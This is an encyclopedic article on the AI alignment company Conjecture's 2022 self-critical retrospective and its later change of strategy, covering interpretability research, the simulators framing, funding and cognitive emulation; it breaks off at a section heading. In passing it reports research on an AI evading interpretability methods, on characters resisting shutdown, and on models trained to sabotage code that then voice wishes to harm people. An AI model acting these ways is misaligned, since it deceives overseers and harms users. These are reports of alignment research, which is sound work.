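# "Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work" and the startup's change of strategy

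## How Conjecture began and how it judged its first eight months

Conjecture is an artificial intelligence company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. On 23 November 2022 the three founders and a colleague, Chris Scammell, published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. The four concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on the alignment problem.

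Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and "capabilities research" makes them more powerful rather than safer. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Engineers choose how to train a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it and leaves no record of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to find that out afterwards.

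### The founding plan

Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that began in 2020 as a chat server and later trained large language models and released them for anyone to use. Conjecture's *Our Story* describes two of these, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, as the largest open releases of their time. Most of Conjecture's early staff also came from EleutherAI. Leahy and Black later gave up their leading roles there. Leahy wrote on EleutherAI's blog that he wanted to give Conjecture his full attention.

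Accounts differ on when the company started. Leahy and colleagues count from March 2022, with three founders and five early employees, and the company-data site Endole gives 9 March 2022 as the date of incorporation in its profile *Conjecture Ltd*. A 2023 critique of the company puts the founding in late 2021. In April 2022 Adam Shimi, an early researcher at the company, invited questions from the public in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), and Leahy said in one answer that Conjecture had been in the making for close to a year. Both dates are therefore defensible, and some of the ideas under review in November were probably older than eight months.

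The company had introduced itself the day before that thread opened. Conjecture (2022) argued in its announcement that a for-profit company with products on the market could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. It said that appealing to more investors would make it easier to pick ones who supported the mission and to promise researchers years of security. The backers it named were mostly technology founders and investors: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Arthur Breitman, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

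Leahy said more bluntly in the question thread that the founders had wanted an investment of about eight digits, and that the philanthropic funders who usually pay for alignment work generally did not give that much to unproven teams with slightly unusual ideas. He had also found that their money came with more hurdles and conditions than venture capital. He said the strategy would change if philanthropists offered $200 million a year for alignment work. Conjecture's products were to come from teams largely separate from the machine-learning engineers, so that product work would not compete much with research.

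The founders kept complete control of the company, so no investor could compel a review like the one of November 2022, which they chose to write. Leahy pledged to remain in control, and at the start of 2026 Endole listed him as the only person with significant control, the British legal category for anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or otherwise directs it. One questioner asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it were the first to build a safe and very powerful AI. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee such a thing to each other, and that he could only point to his record.

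Conjecture based its research plan on three assumptions: very capable AI might arrive soon; larger models with more data and computing power would keep gaining abilities (the "scaling hypothesis"); and the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as able as people across most kinds of task, would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. It therefore focused on prosaic alignment, which deals with systems of the kind already in use and does not depend on a new theory of intelligence.

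From there Conjecture set out three initial directions:

- **New frames for language models.** The main proposal was to treat models like GPT as simulators of many characters and processes, where much earlier alignment thinking had pictured a single agent with goals of its own.
- **Scalable mechanistic interpretability.** The company wanted findings that would hold for models with many billions of parameters, and put less weight on tracing individual circuits. Its examples included finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, and training one language model to label the neurons of another network.
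- **History and philosophy of alignment.** Researchers would map the field's competing approaches, translate between them and go back to ideas that others had dropped too early.

Conjecture would also run an incubator for new researchers, later named Refine. Leahy said he wanted the company to be able, within five years, to use a billion dollars to set up many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment. He thought joining an existing laboratory would have meant compromising on the agenda, because a newcomer could not expect to be given a team to pursue an unfamiliar idea.

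Conjecture's website called it an AGI company, and a commenter in the thread asked how it would avoid contributing to a race among developers. Leahy conceded that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He had no concrete proposal for proving to other companies that Conjecture was not competing with them, beyond stating its commitments and acting on them.

### The test and the verdict

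Leahy and colleagues opened their review by warning that people who have worked harder than ever before, as the staff had, are prone to mistake the work for progress. "Reality does not grade on a curve", they wrote. If powerful AI is coming soon, they argued, alignment research has to move much faster than ordinary science, and a result counts only if it reduces the danger in the time available, however good it is for a team less than a year old. They thought their efforts should have lowered "p(Doom)", the field's slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe.

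By that test, Conjecture reported failure on several fronts. Its research had produced no new method that made neural networks easier to interpret. It had not solved outer alignment, the task of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. For example, rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its raters is a flawed objective if the raters like flattery. The research had also not solved inner alignment, the task of making sure that the trained system pursues the chosen objective and not some other aim that earned the same reward during training. A system with such an aim can look fine until it meets a situation where the aim and the objective call for different behavior. The company's attempts to coordinate with others had not slowed the advance of capabilities relative to safety.

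The post then goes through the company's work under eight headings.

| Heading | Verdict of Leahy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Impressive engineering, but only a means to alignment research |
| Interpretability | A new perspective on what networks represent, with negligible practical use so far |
| Conceptual alignment | A popular post on simulators that experienced researchers did not find helpful; slow progress |
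| Epistemology | Mostly pointed at the hard problem without cutting into it |
| Refine | Helped newcomers into the field; did not generate radically different research agendas |
| Infohazard policy | Others praised these rules on sharing risky findings, but no other organisation publicly committed to similar ones |
| Operations and fiscal sponsorship | A bright spot, though building the field is not direct progress |
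| Raising funds | Took far more time than expected and bent research towards what funders could judge |

The list includes infrastructure, operations and fundraising, which could never have passed a test of this kind, however well the staff did them. "Most of our efforts" were therefore bound to fail it, regardless of the quality of the research. The authors knew this, and for two of the headings they explicitly distinguished useful work from progress.

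### Infrastructure and the London programmes

Conjecture's engineers built their own software for running large language models and doing interpretability experiments on them. Leahy and colleagues rated it comparable to the systems of many large industrial laboratories, and better in some areas, but gave no measurements that would let an outsider check this.

The company had planned this work from the start. In adamShimi's thread, Leahy had said the company would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, and had explained why a small company should train its own models when others were available for free. A team that does so can build the same model at several sizes to see whether an alignment technique still works as the model grows, or can study how a model changes during training. Some behaviour may also appear only in models close to the state of the art, and most of those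 were private. The models would also help with products. The company promised not to push the frontier of capabilities in the process.

The verdict that all this was "only instrumental" seems right but incomplete. Tools improve safety only when someone learns something with them, and after eight months the interpretability team had not produced a method. But the tools could still be useful even if the first research bets failed. Conjecture later described its own language models as the foundation for cognitive emulation, its agenda from 2023 for building AI systems that reason in human-like, bounded and checkable ways. Whether the engineering was worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on one's view of that agenda.

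Conjecture was the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes, which means it received and administered money for them because they lacked the legal or administrative means to do so themselves. One was a London cohort of SERI MATS, which pairs people new to alignment research with experienced mentors. The other was ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Leahy and colleagues took the interest in both as a sign that London could support a larger community of alignment researchers.

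Philanthropy, which had been slow to fund Conjecture's research at the scale it wanted, paid for programmes of this sort. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for a London extension of a MATS cohort that began in Berkeley, and Conjecture provided office space and operations support. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $223,569 to Conjecture for ARENA, which the company was to host. ARENA later outgrew this arrangement, and Good Ventures (2025), in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, records a January 2025 award of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) to ARENA in its own name.

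That is a better record of survival than most eight-month-old projects have, but it is weak evidence of progress on alignment. Repeated grants show that the funder thought the training worthwhile, but they don't show what the graduates went on to discover. It is also unclear how much Conjecture's part mattered, since MATS already existed in California and might well have found another host in London. "Useful, but not progress in itself" is accurate here, though a training programme could hardly be anything else in its first months, because any results would come from other people's later work.

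### What an absolute standard can measure

The way Leahy and colleagues graded their work has much to recommend it. They set aside the encouraging things a young research company hears, such as that its post was popular, its team is talented, or few others are working on the question. They credited their epistemology team with tackling questions that few others engaged with, but added that this comparison was irrelevant. For interpretability, they had a usable test, which was to ask what researchers could now do that they could not do before. A paper can be novel and interesting without enabling researchers to do anything new, and a team that asks only whether the paper is good can miss this.

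A research direction's failure in its first eight months is real, but it is almost no evidence about whether the direction will eventually matter, because good and bad directions alike usually fail that early. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one direction in ten will eventually matter, and that each of those has only a 2 percent chance of a decisive result in its first eight months. A direction with no decisive result by then still has a 9.8 percent chance of mattering, down from 10 percent.

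Conjecture's later history is consistent with this. In *Conjecture*, a look back after two years, Leahy (2024) wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked and that nobody had a solution to alignment. Every laboratory was still failing the retrospective's standard in February 2024, so that standard could not have separated the promising ones from the rest in November 2022. By his account, the first ideas behind cognitive emulation date from the late summer of 2022, became clearer around the turn of the year, and needed about a year more of incremental work before the company was sure of them. Cognitive emulation, the direction he ended up most confident in, was therefore already under way when the retrospective appeared, and it too would have failed the standard.

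The part of the test about capabilities was even harsher. It was strange to expect a start-up in its first year to slow the whole industry relative to safety research. It was stranger because the founders admitted in the same post that they had at first dismissed coordination as intractable and built the company mainly for technical work.

Leahy and colleagues could have replied that if dangerous AI is only a few years off, research that needs ten years is no use even if it is correct, and telling the researchers that they are doing well for their age does not help them. This is the main point of disagreement. Someone who shares those timelines should want to see early signs of a result and should worry when there are none. Eight months of exploration with no breakthrough will seem normal to someone who expects more time, or who thinks that insight in this field tends to come late and all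 at once. The retrospective assumes short timelines, as the company had since its announcement, and does not argue for them.

Even on short timelines, though, an absolute bar cannot rank the work that falls below it. The polytope paper, the simulators post and Refine all failed, and that grade alone gives no reason to continue one and drop another. Conjecture went back to comparisons when deciding what to change. For instance, it defended a switch to faster research cycles on the grounds that its interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Grading on a curve in this way, against its own earlier work, was probably more useful than applying the absolute bar.

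## The research bets: polytopes, simulators and the Refine incubator

Conjecture's first big research bet was an attempt to get around polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron in a neural network to respond to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time, because the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly often have nothing in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) showed a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

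### Polytopes

A common explanation is that a network has to represent more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a dog's nose) than it has neurons. It therefore represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap makes features interfere with each other, but the network can suppress the interference with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

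If this is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. Black and colleagues thought directions were not enough, because a direction's meaning can change with its strength. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the image classifier began to label the picture a cheetah.

A very small network shows why this happens. Give it two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, x1) and h2 = max(0, x2 − 1), and an output y = h1 + 2·h2. Each neuron is either on or off, which splits the plane of possible inputs into four regions with a simple formula in each:

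| Region | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0 and x2 > 1 | both | y = x1 + 2·x2 − 2 |
| x1 > 0 and x2 ≤ 1 | h1 | y = x1 |
| x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 1 | h2 | y = 2·x2 − 2 |
| x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 1 | neither | y = 0 |

At (2, 3) both neurons are on and y = 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. At (2, 0) only h1 is on and y = 2. Scaling an input can move it across a boundary between regions, and the output then may not scale by the same factor. The point (2, 0.5) also gives y = 2, and in a purely linear network, tripling that input would triple the output to 6. Here, tripling it gives (6, 1.5), which is in the region where h2 is also on, so the output is 7.

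With more inputs, the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) had already proved that each on/off pattern in such a network corresponds to one convex polytope. Two neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron switching on or off, so the network usually treats inputs in them similarly. Conjecture's bet was that a group of neighbouring polytopes might therefore have a single meaning even where neurons and directions do not. Black and colleagues proposed this idea and tested three predictions.

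For the first, the team took activations from the image classifier and from GPT-2, grouped nearby ones with a clustering algorithm, and read through the groups. Most had one theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked. This is weaker evidence for polytopes than it looks, because a network that handles similar inputs similarly will give them similar activations whether or not polytopes are the right unit. The team also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2. These were largely monosemantic too (each had one meaning), which is much the same kind of evidence for the simpler theory that directions are the right unit.

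The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between things that differ in meaning. To measure density, the team counted the neurons whose on/off state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class in the trained classifier, but not in an untrained network. The difference was small but almost certainly real (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew in layers closer to the output.

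The third prediction was only partly correct. If polytopes mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, then scaling an activation should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. The team found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between a typical activation and zero, but when they scaled activations up, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues wrote in the paper that they were not sure the gains were worth the added complexity. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they had no way to break the resulting description into parts that a person could understand separately. Leahy, Black and Alfour co-wrote both the paper and the retrospective, so they were partly judging their own work when they called the paper's practical use negligible. Their judgment seems correct. Leahy and colleagues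 also said they had spent too long polishing the paper. They made a similar criticism of a post on how a capable AI might get round interpretability methods, which discussed the problem more thoroughly than earlier work but offered no technical answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Less than a month after the retrospective, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had all worked on the polytope paper, published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a much rougher piece of work that came out of the shorter research cycles the company had just adopted. The report returns to directions, and covers how to find them when they outnumber neurons.

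A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|cᵢ|

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and cᵢ is how strongly the reconstruction uses feature i. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using features at all, so the autoencoder learns to manage with few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

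Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team made artificial data whose features were known. They generated twice as many random feature directions as the data had dimensions and mixed a few at a time. To score the autoencoder, they matched each true feature to the most similar one in the learned dictionary and averaged the similarities. The autoencoder recovered almost all the features, over a nearly tenfold range of λ and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The team had thought the autoencoder might well reconstruct the data accurately without finding the features that generated it.

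On a small language model, the results were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features, and the team could not tell whether any were the real ones. Sharkey later wrote that he regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model whose internal vectors had only 256 dimensions, because many readers took it too seriously. He also noted that the penalty makes feature activations too small. A commenter gave the example of reconstructing the number 2 with a single feature and λ = 1. The autoencoder minimises (2 − x)² + x, so it outputs 1.5 instead of 2.

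Others picked up the idea quickly. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result on artificial data in 2023, as Trenton Bricken at the AI company Anthropic had done. Two larger projects applied the method to language models that year. One was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, with Bricken as lead author. Sharkey supervised the other, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Others had been close to the same idea, and Sharkey estimated that the interim report had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still cited the report first among the works that established the method.

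By then many researchers had lowered their expectations. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, was almost perfect. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, partly because they had helped expose flaws in its datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, reports that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well.

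Whether the features are real is also in doubt. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained networks and for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to Conjecture's, using artificial data with known features, and recovered only 9 percent of them. Success on artificial data depends heavily on the data and the settings, and Conjecture's may have been favorable, which would help explain why its result was so different. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the autoencoder could use 50 features per input instead of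 20.

Even so, the interim report did better than the polytope paper on the retrospective's test for interpretability, which was whether researchers could now do something new. They could extract thousands of candidate features from a language model, label them and turn them up or down. As Sharkey later argued, this somewhat supports the company's decision to publish faster and worry less about polish. But it is only one success, and the same people had just spent months thinking about polysemanticity.

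### Simulators

Conjecture's most visible work on alignment theory was *Simulators*, which a researcher writing as janus published in September 2022. Earlier theorists had mostly pictured a powerful AI as an agent with a goal, a "genie" that follows orders, or an "oracle" that answers questions. In January 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander explained these three types, and janus's argument that GPT is none of them, for a wider audience in *Janus' Simulators* on Astral Codex Ten.

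GPT learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine how a situation develops but are distinct from the people and objects in it. The model is the simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its text are "simulacra", which may have goals that the model does not share. The same model can write both sides of an argument, or kill off a character whose plans it has just described.

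janus summed this up as the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. A good predictor of a beginner's chess games, for example, has to predict the blunders. It follows that a dangerous character in the output does not show that the model has dangerous goals. janus also noted that the model has no direct training incentive to control its own prompts, because it never generates text during training. Some of the standard worries about agents, such as resistance to being shut down, might therefore apply to the characters and not to the model.

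The post was popular, but according to Leahy and colleagues, experienced researchers already had their own intuitions about such models and did not find it helpful. The team also regretted spending months on mainly one output. Specialists might have been unmoved because the post introduced a vocabulary but made few predictions that a sceptic would have disputed, and gave no method for ensuring that a simulator produces only safe characters.

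They had more hope for a later post in the series, janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), which described how further training had made one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002, strangely repetitive. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the original model spread its guesses fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 tended to end on the same sentence even after janus had rewritten part of its answer. janus thought the model looked less like a simulator and more like an agent heading for a particular outcome.

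janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards answers that would score well. But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. It had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. janus added a correction to the top of the post and apologised for helping to spread the mistake, having discussed it with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting. The retrospective mentions the correction too.

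Conjecture's later post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and the post found no consistent sign across several prompts that RLHF narrowed the model's answers. These results cast more doubt on RLHF as the explanation than on the original observations. One commenter replied that the newer model's poems were obviously alike, and that measuring variety one token at a time would miss this because a model can vary its wording and still write the same cheerful poem every time.

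The simulator idea has lasted much better than the retrospective suggested it would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Anthropic's account of how AI assistants work, proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It claims no originality and credits janus and several others. This account helps explain why training a model to slip security flaws into code can also make it say that it wants to harm people. Someone who would sabotage code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. The effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no evidence of malice. The paper also cites evidence from sparse autoencoders. If researchers turn up features that are active when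 human characters are being secretive or sarcastic, the Assistant behaves that way too.

Marks and his co-authors, who are experienced researchers, wrote that they had found the model useful for several years. That counts against the retrospective's verdict, though perhaps only weakly, since others had published similar ideas around the same time and *Simulators* deserves only part of the credit.

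Researchers still disagree about how much the idea explains. Marks and colleagues were unsure whether the underlying model is a neutral engine or has some agency of its own behind the character. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, compared what six models did at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories, with and without an assigned character. In about three cases out of four, the model's default choice was one the character would accept. Where they differed, the model held back when the character would have pressed on. This shows that models have habits of their own that carry over into their characters, but it is not evidence of hidden goals.

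Reinforcement learning is the bigger difficulty. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) compares two chess programs, one trained to imitate grandmasters and the other trained by reinforcement to win. Both act like agents, but only the first is simulating a player. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues that no real superintelligence appears in the training text, so a model that reinforcement learning makes superintelligent has no good character to imitate and may end up with values that people would not endorse. A commenter answered that the traits instilled earlier would mostly persist as the model improved. How serious the difficulty is depends largely on how much of a future system's ability comes from imitating people and how much from being rewarded for results.

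### Refine and the epistemology team

Conjecture set up the Refine incubator to produce researchers with radically different agendas, hoping that one of them would find an approach to alignment that the field had missed. Adam Shimi, who ran it, published *What I Learned Running Refine* the day after the retrospective. Of the five participants in the first cohort, two were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and the last felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the cohort 0 out of 5 against the original aim.

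Shimi blamed the way he had set up the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where interest in AI risk was already common, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment work right away, could cope with the insecurity of independent research, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. The programme had consisted mostly of discussing a couple of theoretical ideas and giving feedback, and he wished he had started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it.

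The participants were much happier with Refine than Shimi was. All five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Between them they published about 25 posts. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come away with a deep understanding of the problem, although he also received negative feedback.

A score of zero was probably too harsh, at least as a judgment on the programme. Very few people come up with a radically new research agenda. If one strong newcomer in twenty could do it, a cohort of five would produce none about 77 percent of the time. Shimi also scored the participants only weeks after they had finished. His doubts about the programme's aim are more persuasive. He wrote that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what solving alignment requires, to the next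 generation, and that this is a poor plan if time is short.

Conjecture did not run a second Refine cohort. Shimi thought that other programmes, especially MATS, now did most of what he had wanted Refine to do. A commenter pointed out that MATS did not particularly encourage new agendas. Shimi replied that MATS would probably fall short mainly in attracting people from very different backgrounds, which Refine had not managed to do either.

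Shimi went back to Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how alignment research could make progress: why the problem is hard, why it needs several approaches, and what researchers could learn from the history of science. He had shared some of these ideas with the organisers of MATS, mostly about how messy scientific progress has usually been and how useful mistakes can be, and he believed they planned to include them in a later programme. He justified the move by saying that hardly anyone else was doing such work, but Leahy and colleagues had dismissed that comparison as irrelevant the day before.

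## Money, products and the change of direction

Leahy and colleagues were as critical of how they had run the company as of its research. They wrote in the retrospective that they had given priority to the established philanthropic funders of alignment work. This effort took much longer than they expected and used up senior staff time that could have gone to research. For a few months, the company also shaped its research to be easy for these funders to understand and judge.

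This is odd, because Conjecture had chosen to be a for-profit company partly to avoid depending on such funders. By November, Leahy and his co-authors thought they should have started on products sooner and put more effort into raising venture capital. Their new funding strategy was largely a return to the one they had announced at the start.

Leahy and colleagues had also polished their work too much. They had overestimated how much this would help them raise money, and they admitted that they had not wanted to embarrass themselves. A funder can judge a finished paper more easily than ten short experiments, so a team seeking money has a reason to finish the paper even after it has stopped learning from it. Polish also helps other researchers understand and check a result before they use it, but it could not give the polytope paper a practical use.

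### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, twelve days before the retrospective came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, was one of Conjecture's investors. He had also paid for the FTX Future Fund, which in less than a year had become one of the larger funders of work on AI risk. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

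Conjecture had lost a backer who might have invested again. A bankrupt investor can't simply withdraw an investment, so Conjecture did not automatically lose the money he had already put in, although administrators may try to recover it. The wider shortage of funding probably mattered more, because organisations that had counted on the Future Fund now had to turn to the few large funders that remained, including those Conjecture had been courting.

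Leahy and colleagues mentioned only "recent events", and wrote that alignment had been short of money even before then. They did not blame FTX for their change of strategy, and the timing mostly supports them. They already had a product team and some early demonstrations, which would have been hard to put together in twelve days. They were also recruiting for at least nine roles, so they are unlikely to have expected to run out of money within weeks.

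### One agenda: cognitive emulation

The first change was to replace many research projects with one unifying agenda. Leahy and colleagues still thought a wider range of projects gave the best chance of success, but they could not afford it. They promised a post on how mechanistic interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools would fit together.

Three months later, on 25 February 2023, Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*, in which Leahy and Alfour set out its new main research direction. They now proposed to build "predictably boundable" systems rather than build an aligned AGI directly. The builders of such a system can say in advance what it will not be able to do. They thought building these systems would be far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

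Developers who want to align a system more capable than people have to give it the right aims and check that it will keep to them in situations nobody has tested. They only have to know a system's limits to bound it, but large language models make even that difficult. A company trains one model end to end, discovers afterwards what it can do, and often cannot explain how it reaches an answer. Leahy and Alfour called this unexplained part "magic" and wanted as little of it as possible.

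Conjecture's solution was cognitive emulation, which meant building systems that imitate human reasoning. Such a system should be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. To check a contract for a law firm, it would list the clauses, compare each with the relevant rule, write down any conflicts and then draw a conclusion, instead of asking one model for a verdict on the whole contract. Language models might still carry out single steps, and a lawyer could read the result of each one. People have long experience of supervising human reasoning and know roughly what it can achieve, so a system confined to it should produce fewer surprises.

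The argument depends on whether the visible steps produce the answer. A language model can write a sensible chain of reasoning but reach its conclusion some other way, and then reading the chain sets no limit on what the model can do. Each step in a long chain also has to be very reliable. If each of 20 steps is right 99 percent of the time, all of them are right only about 82 percent of the time. Speed and numbers are also a problem, because a thousand copies of a human-level reasoner, each working much faster than a person, could do things that no person can.

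Two of Conjecture's own posts point to another difficulty. *Biases are engines of cognition* (November 2022) argued that each so-called bias exploits some regularity in the world, and that enough of them together produced general intelligence. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, published eight days before the proposal, described how people's political values interfere with their ability to accept evidence. If human thinking is this entangled, a system that works in clean, separate steps does not closely resemble it, and a faithful imitation would be hard to check. The emulation would probably have to copy how people reason at their most careful, in a written proof or an audit, and omit much of what makes them intelligent.

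Conjecture kept to this agenda, and Leahy was still confident in it in his two-year review of February 2024. But Conjecture posted eight articles on its site in the year after the proposal, and none was a technical report on a working cognitive emulation. In a later roadmap, for 2025 and beyond, the company extended its worries about AI systems nobody understands to software in general, using phrases such as "carcinogenic complexity" and "software senescence".

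### The researchers who left

Interpretability played a smaller part in the new agenda than the retrospective had suggested. In November 2022, Leahy and his co-authors had reported that their interpretability team was learning faster than ever. In March 2023, he argued in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that mechanistic interpretability might not help to make AGI safe and would, by default, probably do more harm than good.

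Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had written the report on sparse autoencoders, soon joined the founding team of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation announced in May 2023. janus, who wrote *Simulators*, also left Conjecture. According to Endole, Sid Black, one of the three founders, resigned as a director in December 2023.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the researchers left because the agenda had changed, or the agenda changed partly because they were leaving. Conjecture lost most of the people behind the two lines of research that later proved most influential. In his blog post *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), Millidge lists joining Conjecture and helping to "start the SAE boom" (SAE: sparse autoencoder) among his achievements of the decade.

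The company as a whole did not shrink much: it reported 25 employees in 2023 and 21 in 2024.

### Faster and rougher publication

Leahy and colleagues also announced shorter research cycles, which they described as OODA loops, the American military strategist John Boyd's term for repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The team would run quick experiments and use each result to choose the next, where it had previously spent months on a single question. They would also publish more quickly, and warned that some of the results would be imperfect or even stupid. Many interpretability researchers had told them that there was a lot of useful knowledge in the field from short experiments that nobody wrote up.

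The number of articles on Conjecture's site, leaving out the retrospective itself, shows a sharp change that did not last:

| Period | Articles | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April to 22 November 2022 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 24 November 2022 to 25 February 2023 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 26 February 2023 to 24 February 2024 | 8 | 0.7 |

The articles from the busy three months were also rougher, as promised. *Searching for Search*, on how to find out whether a language model plans by searching through options, opened by admitting that its authors were still confused and hoped to confuse others enough to get their help. Another post used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to split the tables of weights inside GPT models into separate directions, and matched each direction to words, which often formed groups with a clear shared meaning. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* studied a routine step in which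 a network rescales its activations, and said that thinking in polytopes or directions was unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding it. It appeared eight days after the retrospective and was the kind of quick correction the new policy was supposed to encourage.

Conjecture published more slowly after the cognitive emulation proposal. Only one of the next eight articles, which described a method for working out what the parts of a network do, came from Conjecture's own interpretability research. The departures probably explain much of this, but secrecy may also have contributed, because the promise to publish faster never covered findings that Conjecture considered dangerous. The number of articles therefore doesn't show how much the company found.

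### Lemma Labs and the products

Conjecture planned to sell its products through Lemma Labs, a separately branded arm. The strategy was to build many demonstrations quickly, test them with people outside the company and develop the ones that caught on. The first product was Verbalize, a transcription tool released in early 2023. It made commercial sense because many businesses need transcripts, but it had no obvious connection with alignment.

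Leahy and colleagues made two promises about this work, one of which was that they would not build models beyond the state of the art in order to have products. This was easy for a company of Conjecture's size to promise, since the leading laboratories could spend far more on training. The limit also rose each time another company released a stronger model, so Conjecture could then build a stronger one too without breaking its word.

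They also said that the product team would use Conjecture's infrastructure without taking resources away from research. This is plausible for engineers' time, because the product team had separate staff, but less so for the founders' attention. The founders said that fundraising had already consumed their attention, and customers would need some of it too. Cognitive emulation later blurred the distinction between product work and research, because Conjecture hoped to sell systems built on the same principles it was researching.

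Conjecture's accounts suggest that its products did not pay for its research. Endole shows no turnover figure, which small British companies need not publish, but the company's cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024, to £2.86 million. Its liabilities fell from about £21.1 million to £376,000 over the same year. Conjecture can't have repaid that much from its cash, so most likely investors had given it loans that could be converted into shares, and then converted them. That would have cleared the debt without bringing in new money. At the 2024 rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about seven months. The company was still active a year after the period covered by those accounts, so it must have raised more, earned more or spent less.

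### From an infohazard policy to a campaign

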